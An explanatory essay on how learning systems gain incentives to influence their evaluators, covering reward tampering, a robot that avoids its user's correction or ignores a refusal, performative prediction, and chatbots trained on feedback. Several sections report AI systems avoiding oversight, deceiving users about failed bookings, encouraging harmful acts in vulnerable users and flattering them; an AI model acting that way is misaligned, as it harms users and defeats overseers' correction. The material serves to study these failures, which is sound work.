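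A path on a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If users with mild and strong opinions clicked at the same rates, the diagram could keep the same arrows, but the algorithm would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. Even that conclusion depends on the diagram having no missing arrows, and a diagram doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

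Researchers still use the method in this limited way. *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner can have a control incentive over every later state and reward, while the short-sighted learner it proposes has one only over the results of the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same kind of diagram to study how to get a system to report what it knows.

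### Rocks and diamonds

The reward-tampering paper applies these ideas to a learner that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. People want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the learner's reward is

*a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values are *a* = +1 and *b* = −1, but the learner starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. Each number has a tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the number's sign. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both numbers to their intended values.

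A standard learner maximises whatever reward arrives. Its best plan is to make both numbers +1 and then collect everything.

A second design scores every predicted future with its current numbers, so a later change to them brings no reward in itself. But the change would still affect the learner's later actions. A learner that accounts for this avoids the user to protect its current numbers, because a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. A learner that plans as if it will always act on its current numbers has no reason to protect them, and it neither avoids the user nor steps on the other tiles to change the numbers.

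A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's input as evidence about it. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds.

Suppose we have one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Once each learner has finished moving things, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Learner | What it does | By its own numbers | By the intended numbers |
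|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both numbers +1, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current numbers, protects them | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current numbers, ignores later changes | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learner | Seeks out the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same outcome, but only the direct learner has a reason to seek the correction. If the user were some distance off the route, the learner in the third row would keep gathering rocks.

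### A robot that avoids its user

A learner that is uncertain about the standard will not necessarily ask about it. An unsigned page on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, shows this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from what they do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano very probably wrote the page, since Arbital hosted *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* and he mentioned in a 2016 discussion a post of his own that offers two approaches to the same problem.

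A robot has to deliver a parcel to the user's home or office. It assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the parcel at home and 40% to the office. Delivering to the right place earns a reward of 1, and delivering to the wrong place earns 0. The robot picks the most likely reward function, "home", and maximises it. One route home passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch and would correct the robot if it had the wrong destination.

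Under the "home" function, delivering to the house is worth 1. Meeting the user is worth only 0.6, because it brings a 40% chance of ending up at the office, where delivery is worth 0. The robot would therefore accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to avoid the user. The grid learner that protects its numbers makes the same mistake. Averaging the two functions makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because going straight home is then worth 0.6 and meeting the user is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

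One of the page's two remedies gives the robot the fixed goal of doing what the user wants, and treats what the user wants as an ordinary unknown fact. Going home without asking is then worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1, so the robot would accept a detour to meet the user that lowered the value by up to 0.4. This remedy is direct learning, and it handles information about preferences the same way as information about traffic.

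### Why a forced answer is worth nothing

Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner can have only one instrumental goal for the user's data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The result needs three assumptions:

- The data are private to the learner, so they affect the rest of the world only through what the learner does.
- The data carry no information about how the world works, only about the intended standard.
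- The reward does not depend on the data themselves.

Under the first and third assumptions, the data can affect the reward only through the learner's own actions. The second assumption means that the data can guide those actions only by revealing the standard.

Each assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the office staff overhear the user say "home" and lock up early, the answer has changed the world, and the robot may prefer one answer to the other. If the user's reactions reveal which roads are closed, the robot may try to provoke reactions to find out. And if the robot earns extra reward whenever the user says "well done", it has a reason to get the user to say it.

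When the assumptions hold, they explain the difference between a useful question and tampering. Suppose the delivery robot could make the user say "home" regardless of what the user wanted. It would hear the same word in either case, so its belief would stay at 60% and it would gain nothing by asking. An honest answer raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1 because it depends on what the user wants, and forcing the answer removes that dependence.

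The idea that a free answer cannot hurt comes from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives it as

Σ P(*e*) max E[*U* | *e*] ≥ max E[*U*], summed over the possible answers *e*,

where *U* is the reward and each maximum is over the available actions. The learner must maximise expected reward and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real systems will meet these conditions. A learner that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also too much computation for most realistic problems, and any chance of updating wrongly creates some situations in which refusing to learn is the better choice.

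Direct learning also does not settle how the learner measures its success. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the learner sees in the goal area, and the learner can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the learner's beliefs about the grid instead of from the image. A learner that knows it has taped up a picture does not believe it has collected a diamond. But people have to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the learner may find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

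### Could such a learner still manipulate people?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that learners of this kind would still manipulate people, because researchers had no adequate model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. In the comments, he and Christiano discussed the delivery robot. Armstrong supposed that going to the office takes more energy and that the robot's standard is whatever the human says if asked. The robot would then force the human to say "home" if it could. Christiano replied that this setup was strange, because the usual model fixes the person's wishes before the robot acts, a point Shah also made in 2020. Armstrong answered that he had not yet seen a decent proposal for fixing them in advance.

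Another commenter, jessicata, put numbers on the heroin example that Armstrong used again in 2020. A machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. The drug is worth +5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. In the machine's model, the person's later statement about whether they like it has an 80% chance of being correct, whether or not the machine has given them the drug. Forcing the drug on them has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and provides no extra information, so the machine doesn't do it.

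The answer changes if the machine uses one model to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose it correctly predicts that anyone who has had heroin will say they like it, but still treats the statement as 80% reliable. The probability it assigns to the person liking heroin will rise to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and it will value the drug at about +2.3. It can predict this in advance, so it gives the drug. Jessicata described a two-model design like this as a guess at what Armstrong had in mind, and said that nobody had recommended it. Armstrong denied that he meant it, and returned to a machine that assumes people are always rational.

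Christiano argued that a learner with a single model would have no motive to manipulate people, even if the model were wrong. If the learner doesn't notice that it affects what people say, it won't try to do so, and if it does notice, it won't take their words at face value. This seems right about motive, but Armstrong's version of the heroin example shows that a learner can do harm without a motive to manipulate.

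The two-model design is also more plausible than it sounds. A learner can check its predictions of what people will say, but not its assumptions about what their words reveal about their wishes, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it never observes the intended reward function. The designers have to specify how words relate to wishes. They commonly assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, which is a poor description of someone the machine has drugged or threatened.

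### Corrections that the learner ignores

A direct learner follows a correction only to the extent that it believes the correction. Neth discusses a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always approves a good booking and rejects a bad one, asking and obeying is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob does slightly better by asking.

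Neth then supposes that Rob might mishear Alice. If it hears 2% of her answers as their opposite, asking and obeying is worth only about 39.7, and Rob does better to book without asking. If it asks anyway and hears "no", there is still about a 16% chance that she said "yes" and the booking would gain 45 on average, and an 84% chance that she said "no" and it would lose 5 on average. Booking is therefore worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob goes ahead even though it heard her refuse.

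If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice gains from this on average. If Rob has overestimated how much she likes expensive hotels, it ignores the answer that could have corrected the mistake. A learner also has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. An answer was worth up to 0.4 to the delivery robot when it was 60% sure, but only 0.01 when it was 99% sure, whether or not the confidence was justified. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports that critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that anyone would know how to set up such a learner correctly, even if it became possible to build one.

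Everitt and colleagues propose a safeguard that uses an idea from the third learner in the grid. Under it, the direct learner plans as if its learning method will not change, so it has no reason to stop people from changing that method. If it starts to ignore good corrections, its users can switch it to the simpler rule of following whatever reward function they have currently set.

### Harmful ways to find out

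A learner that seeks only better information may still get it by bad means, such as forcefully interrogating its user, an example from Everitt and colleagues. A truthful answer is worth 0.4 to the delivery robot however the robot gets it. If the robot's reward depends only on where the parcel ends up, the user's distress under interrogation doesn't reduce that reward. If every reward function the robot considers possible also penalizes the distress, it will interrogate the user only when it expects the penalty to be less than 0.4.

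Deception can be informative too. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which each side may see only part of the situation. In one example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about who made the processor. Both available machines use ordinary processors, so if she saw them accurately, her choice would reveal only her weak preference. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, sees which she picks, and uses what it learns to choose machines for her later.

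The assistant uses the answer to serve the user's preferences and has not changed them. By the definitions used so far, this is exploration rather than evaluator shaping, although many users would object to it. So the working hypothesis can classify an action correctly without determining whether it is acceptable.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs the trick if the two can communicate freely, because the user can say what she prefers. But the proof assumes that communicating takes no time or effort, and they expect real exchanges to take time and sometimes fail. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions can't ask about each one, so a false display may still look like the easier way to learn.

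The other remedy on the Arbital page addresses the methods themselves. People have views about how a robot should behave as well as where it should deliver the parcel, and most would say it should not avoid them to escape correction. A robot could learn these views the same way it learns where to deliver. These views would probably also rule out interrogation and faked choices, provided the robot learned them before it had a reason to use either.

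## Is changing the population a form of learning?

The robots in the last two sections could influence the people or rules that set their goals. Lenders and news feeds can raise their scores in another way, by changing the people whose behaviour they predict. The lender whose unpleasant service drove away applicants with irregular incomes did this, and scoring its new results under the old rules did not reveal it. Research on performative prediction, in which predictions influence the outcomes they predict, provides a formula that does reveal it.

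### Two ways to lower the same error

A model's risk is its average loss. Ordinary machine learning measures risk on a population that stays the same whichever model is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, let the population depend on the model. If θ is a model, D(θ) stands for the population's features and outcomes once people have reacted to it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on those data:

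PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Now let φ be the model in use today and θ a possible replacement. Adding and subtracting the loss that θ would have on today's data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the present population. The bracketed term is the change in its loss caused by the change in the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe lowering the first term as learning and lowering the bracketed term as steering.

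Suppose a news feed has 1,000 users and predicts whether each of them will click on a post. Its predictions are 90% accurate for half the users and 60% accurate for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A better model that raises the 60% to 70% would bring overall accuracy to 80%. The feed could also reach 80% without improving its predictions, by showing posts that drive away 250 of the harder-to-predict users. It would then be correct for 450 + 150 = 600 of the remaining 750. Overall accuracy would also be 80% if accuracy for the harder group rose to 65% and a third of that group left.

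| What the feed does | Learning term: error on the original users | Steering term: change in error because users changed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Predicts the difficult group better | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Drives away half of the difficult group | 25% | −5 points | 20% |
| Does a little of each | 22.5% | −2.5 points | 20% |

A company that tracks only accuracy cannot tell the last three rows apart. To separate the terms, it has to test the new model on the users it had before the change, for instance with records saved before the launch. The result depends on which model it treats as φ. If the company takes its baseline after the 250 users have left, the learning term is 20% and the steering term is zero. A company that updates its baseline every month will count each group of departures only in the month it happens and never measure the total.

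### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish *stable* models from *optimal* ones. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of the available models.

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be recast as lending. Half of a lender's applicants have strong applications and half have weak ones. Without the lender's influence, 70% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group would repay. But the lender charges more to people it considers risky, so its forecasts affect repayment. For every ten points a forecast is above or below 50%, the true repayment rate moves another two points in the same direction. When the lender forecasts 70% for the strong group, 74% repay. It retrains, forecasts 74%, and 74.8% repay. Retraining eventually settles on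 the stable model, which forecasts 75% for the strong group and 25% for the weak one, exactly matching the rates at which they repay.

The optimal model forecasts repayment rates of 83% and 17% for the two groups, but 77% and 23% then repay. Its forecasts are wrong by nearly seven points in each group, yet its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188). The exaggerated forecasts make the safe applicants safer and the risky ones riskier, so both groups become easier to predict. This harms the weak group, which pays more and defaults more often than it would under the stable model.

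Retraining leads to a stable model if the population reacts weakly and smoothly enough and the loss function has a suitable shape, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that selective labels can undermine this guarantee. Stability is not necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can match the outcomes they produce in every group and still explain none of the variation. For example, everyone in a town might follow an app that forecasts which of two cafés will be busier. If the app gives each café a 50% chance, people choose at random, so the forecast has the odds right but is useless. If it names the first café, everyone goes there and the forecast is right every time. Anyone who checked only whether the forecasts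 matched the outcomes would approve of both, and might conclude that the app did not affect where people went.

### Who is able to steer?

The café app can steer only because everyone follows it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this ability. For each action a firm could take, such as deploying a different model, they compare every person's present data with the data that person would have after the action, and average the differences. The firm's performative power is the largest average that any of its actions could produce:

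P = max over actions *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))], summed over all *N* people *u*.

Here *z*(*u*) is a person's data now, *z*_f(*u*) is the same person's data if the firm takes action *f*, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. Suppose 1,000 commuters cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and switching counts as a distance of 1. A navigation app that can make 600 of them switch has a power of 0.6, while a small competitor that can make 20 switch has a power of 0.02.

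Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on today's data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above that of the optimal model, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. If *L* is 1, the small app loses at most 0.08 by ignoring its own influence. It cannot gain much by steering, so it mostly has to learn, much as a small seller in a competitive market has to accept the going price. For the large app the limit is 2.4, which is no constraint if the loss is always between 0 and 1. A firm with high power may gain by steering, but only if it can cause the right kind of change.

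Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rough calculation of this kind for Google's power over a shopping-comparison site. In online experiments, moving the top search result down consistently cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average effect for those two positions is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google can then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Only the 66% comes from the experiments, so the result illustrates the method more than it measures Google's power.

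In Hardt and colleagues' analysis, competition limits this power because people will adapt to a firm's model only as far as its service is worth more to them than the alternatives. If two firms offer identical services, the power of each can fall to zero. But competition also makes it easier to drive people away. The 250 users in the earlier example will leave sooner if another feed is available. The measure counts their departure only if the data include who still uses the service. A small feed may therefore be able to select its readers even if it can't change their tastes.

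Firms that cannot steer a population individually can still change it together. Suppose hundreds of small lenders all charge the newly self-employed 20% interest, and more of these borrowers default as a result. No single lender can alter that default rate, so each treats it as a fact and sets its prices accordingly. Their forecasts are self-fulfilling even though none of them is steering. Hardt and colleagues analyze a theoretical market with many equal firms and find that the result approaches the stable model of a single firm that serves everyone. If the lenders colluded, they would have a monopolist's power and could choose the optimal model instead.

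### Does a learner find out more by changing people?

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) argue that changing a population tends to make it harder to learn about. They consider a job centre that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and sends the people at highest risk to training. If the training works, people with poor prospects find jobs quickly. A model retrained on their records may then wrongly rate their original prospects as good. As the centre helps more people, its records contain less information about how job seekers manage without help.

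Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the wider population than on its own sample. The limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data change after the predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them false. A routing app might be tested in San Francisco, where drivers behave as it forecasts, and then fail in the rest of the Bay Area because drivers there do the opposite.

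To illustrate the limits, they used German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than about 0.3. They attribute about 0.02 of this to the limited size of the sample and 0.29 to the changed records. A margin of 0.3 is wide, since a model that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69 on this scale.

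The 0.02 also appears to be too low. The calculation takes a square root, but the underlying lemma requires a fourth root for data with four features, which would give about 0.2. The records contain no predictions from 2012, so they cannot show that predictions caused any of the 1,816 changes.

A second exercise used data on 41,585 people who had lost their jobs that year. Rodemann and colleagues simulated sending the riskiest 1% to 50% of them to training, and assumed that everyone trained found work. With the constants in their appendix, the part of the limit that comes from changed outcomes grew from 5.6 when 1% were trained to about 40 when half were. But such a model's loss on any one person cannot exceed about 5.3, so even the lowest of these limits is too high to be informative. The exercise illustrates the direction of the trade-off, but the size of the effect on real predictions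 remains unknown.

The trade-off is also weaker when the learner controls who gets changed. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study predictions that affect people's outcomes but not their features or who is in the population. They prove that data from randomly assigned decisions can be enough to find near-optimal rules for many goals at once. A job centre could hold a lottery for training places among people at similar risk, then compare the winners with the losers. The centre would learn from changing people, as a lender does when it approves some loans at random. Its records become misleading when it cannot separate the effect of training from what would have happened anyway.

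Even without a lottery, the altered records can help estimate how many people will react. Rodemann and colleagues advise using them for that and keeping the model from before anyone reacted, which has the tightest limit on its error.

### Collision warnings and news feeds

A collision warning succeeds when the crash it predicts doesn't happen. *Advanced driver assistance*, a page from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that warnings alone reduce rear-end crashes by 27%. A larger study, described in Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear end crashes, two studies* (2022), found a reduction of 16%. In that study, cars that also brake automatically had 49% fewer such crashes, but those cars act on their own predictions.

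Suppose a system gives a warning in exactly the 100 situations that would otherwise end in a crash, and drivers avoid 27 of those crashes. If the system is scored on forecast accuracy, its effect on drivers makes its score worse, because it had no errors on the old data and now has 27 false alarms. If it is scored on the number of crashes, the same effect improves its score from 100 to 73. The number of crashes in the old data does not depend on a model's predictions, so under this second score the learning term is 100 for every model, and the whole improvement comes from changing what drivers do.

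Kim and Perdomo express this difference with two loss functions. Squared error is low when the forecast is accurate. The loss 1 − *y*, where *y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, depends only on the outcome. Their example is schools that predict which pupils will drop out. If the schools then help those pupils graduate, the predictions will look inaccurate, although the system has done what the schools wanted.

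Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments test when learners come to exploit such shifts, distinguish good cases from bad ones by their purpose. The warning changes its data in a way that serves the goal of reducing collisions. A news feed that manipulates its readers does not serve the goal of better predicting its existing readers' interests. People want accurate predictions so that the feed can show them things they would like to read, and driving away 250 readers improves accuracy without helping any of those 250.

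Driving people away changes the standard only if the population is part of it. If the company set out to measure accuracy for whoever uses the feed this month, the standard is the same after the departures. If it set out to measure accuracy for the 1,000 people it served in January, it is now measuring something else under the same name, and driving those people away is evaluator shaping. Similarly, if a teacher persuades the weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day, the questions and marking stay the same, but hardly anyone would accept the class average. Unlike in active testing, no weighting of the 750 remaining users can guarantee the right answer for those who left.

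Changing people who stay in the population is different. When a warning makes a driver brake in time, it improves what the standard measures, as most useful work does. The driver is still among the drivers the accident statistics cover, and the definition of a crash hasn't changed, so the warning has changed neither the evaluator nor the standard. It also isn't exploration, because nobody gives the warning to gather information. The working hypothesis doesn't account for this kind of influence.

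News readers are a harder case because they may also evaluate the feed. If the company counts a click as a sign that the reader was pleased, the reader is the evaluator, and a feed that changes readers' tastes until they click more is shaping its evaluator. Drivers do not evaluate the warning system in this way, since a crash is counted as a crash regardless of what they think of the alarm.

A change that serves its intended purpose can still be harmful, because that purpose may be one that only some of the people affected share. The lender that drives away people with irregular incomes gets the fewer defaults it wants, but those people may have lost their best chance of a loan. Any judgement of the harm has to include them, even though they no longer appear in the lender's data. This conflict hardly arises with collision warnings, since drivers, insurers and manufacturers all want fewer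 crashes.

It also matters whether people know what is influencing them. A collision warning is just as effective for a driver who understands how it works. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies institutions that let people react to one model while another determines their outcomes. A lender that wants customers with nowhere else to borrow might tell applicants that closing their other credit accounts will improve their chances, although doing so has no effect on its decision. This influence depends on deception, because applicants who knew the truth would keep their accounts open.

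A ban on changing people would go too far. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They usually prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Suppose a reader finds an excellent article on astronomy and from then on clicks on every post about the subject. The feed can now predict that reader more easily, and its steering term is negative. The term would also be negative if the feed had worn the reader down with repetition until they clicked on anything familiar.

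## When does training reward a system for using its influence?

A news feed could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Whether it learns to do this depends on how its developers train it and how they choose between versions. Krueger and colleagues would call the incentive hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that follows. Running 20 feeds side by side for a month and keeping the most accurate one would reveal the incentive, because each feed's accuracy over the month depends on which readers come back.

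Driving readers away is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's input data that its own behaviour causes. Snow also changes the data for a crash-prediction system that learned from summer driving, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the system's behaviour didn't cause it.

It is hard to tell which incentives training has revealed by observing a real product, because a feed that does not change its readers may lack the capacity or the data to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

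### A wrong guess that pays off later

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers, A and B, in every round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on B. If A normally has a variance of 1, this guess also lowers the average squared error on A by 1 in the next round, so the total error falls. A learner fails the test if it makes such guesses.

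Ordinary training passed because it adjusts the guesses after each round to reduce that round's error. The reduction in error from using influence comes one round too late to affect that adjustment.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. A learner whose guess for B happens to be above 0.5 has a lower total error after a few rounds, so the procedure copies it. With large populations the learners often failed, although each one still adjusted its guesses using only the current round. Larger populations contain more unusual learners to copy, and shorter intervals give more chances to copy them.

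The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from the reward in the next. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner would be giving up reward now to improve its own future situation, as a feed does when it reshapes its audience.

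Again, ordinary training passed and population-based training often failed. Some populations kept cooperating even when the procedure compared learners after every round, which seems too soon for a learner to benefit from having cooperated. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the procedure copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns ½, but the original defector earns −½ because it also defected in the previous round. By the same rules, both earn −½ a round later, and the procedure starts replacing them with cooperators.

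The learner also cooperated when the researchers replaced population-based training with a different outer loop, an algorithm that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over several rounds.

Some learners failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action, and in this test it didn't record the previous move. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½, so the two averages can be almost equal. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, and in longer experiments some runs were still doing so after 50,000 rounds. These failures needed a contrived start, with one invented memory of defecting after a defection and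 a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that setting a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then gives up some reward, while the next learner in that copy benefits. This removes the advantage that made the outer loop copy cooperators. There must be more learners than rounds between comparisons, or a learner may return to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier cooperation.

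In both tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training. None of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round a reader arrives, usually from one of the more loyal types, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put on top. Seeing an article makes that type of reader more interested in similar ones. Their loyalty also changes depending on how much the top article interests them. The audience therefore shifts under any training method, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would make it shift more.

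Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred rounds. Faster learning alone might explain some of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training had changed their audience more than those without it when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. This pattern depended on the simulation's settings, in particular on loyalty changing faster than interests.

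Context swapping mostly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it did not noticeably reduce the shift when there was one. All the copies began with the same readers, but their audiences soon diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience was often poorly suited to the next. A real company would face the same problem, because it cannot keep 20 identical populations of readers.

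### Chatbots that learn from simulated users

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can create a similar incentive, because the users become its evaluators. The chatbot can get a higher rating by giving a better answer, but also by changing the user's views, misleading the user about the facts, or catering to views the user already holds.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced all three effects in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

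| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | Effect on the rater |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use | Encourage it | Caters to an existing wish |
| User asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Caters to existing views |
| Booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | Misleads about the facts, or changes what the user wants |
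| User is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers | Misleads, and changes the user's decision |

The last situation is the clearest case of evaluator shaping. Simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore raise its later ratings by first persuading users to take that step. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

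They also tested what happens when most users give sensible ratings. In one version, only 2% of the users seeking support rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily).

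Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect. Even when ordinary safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they barely reduced the harmful encouragement, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. In the booking task, the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling, because changing what users wanted earned more reward once false statements were blocked.

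The main weakness of this evidence is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including what those users would reward. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit such ratings, but they don't show how many real people give them.

### What real users reward

Meta tested this kind of training on its own chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

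| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, and did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

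This was mostly catering. The chatbot used a warmer tone that users already liked, and it had a habit of saying goodbye that the reward model wrongly scored as a sign of quality. The goodbyes didn't mislead users about any facts, and the study did not measure whether anyone's views changed. Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They suggest using the predictions, with other checks, to decide which versions to release. That would add a second stage of selection for hearts, which would apply even to models never trained on them.

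Such a loop contributed to a failure at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

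Ratings affected the update first in training and then in the decision to launch it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, a small-scale test suggested that users liked the new model, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' preference and launched the model. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

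The update catered to what users already felt or wanted to hear. It may also have strengthened those feelings, but OpenAI gives no measurements of that effect or of how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour concerns even when user tests look good, which would weaken the outer loop.

A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, take over their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a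 thumbs-up more often than average.

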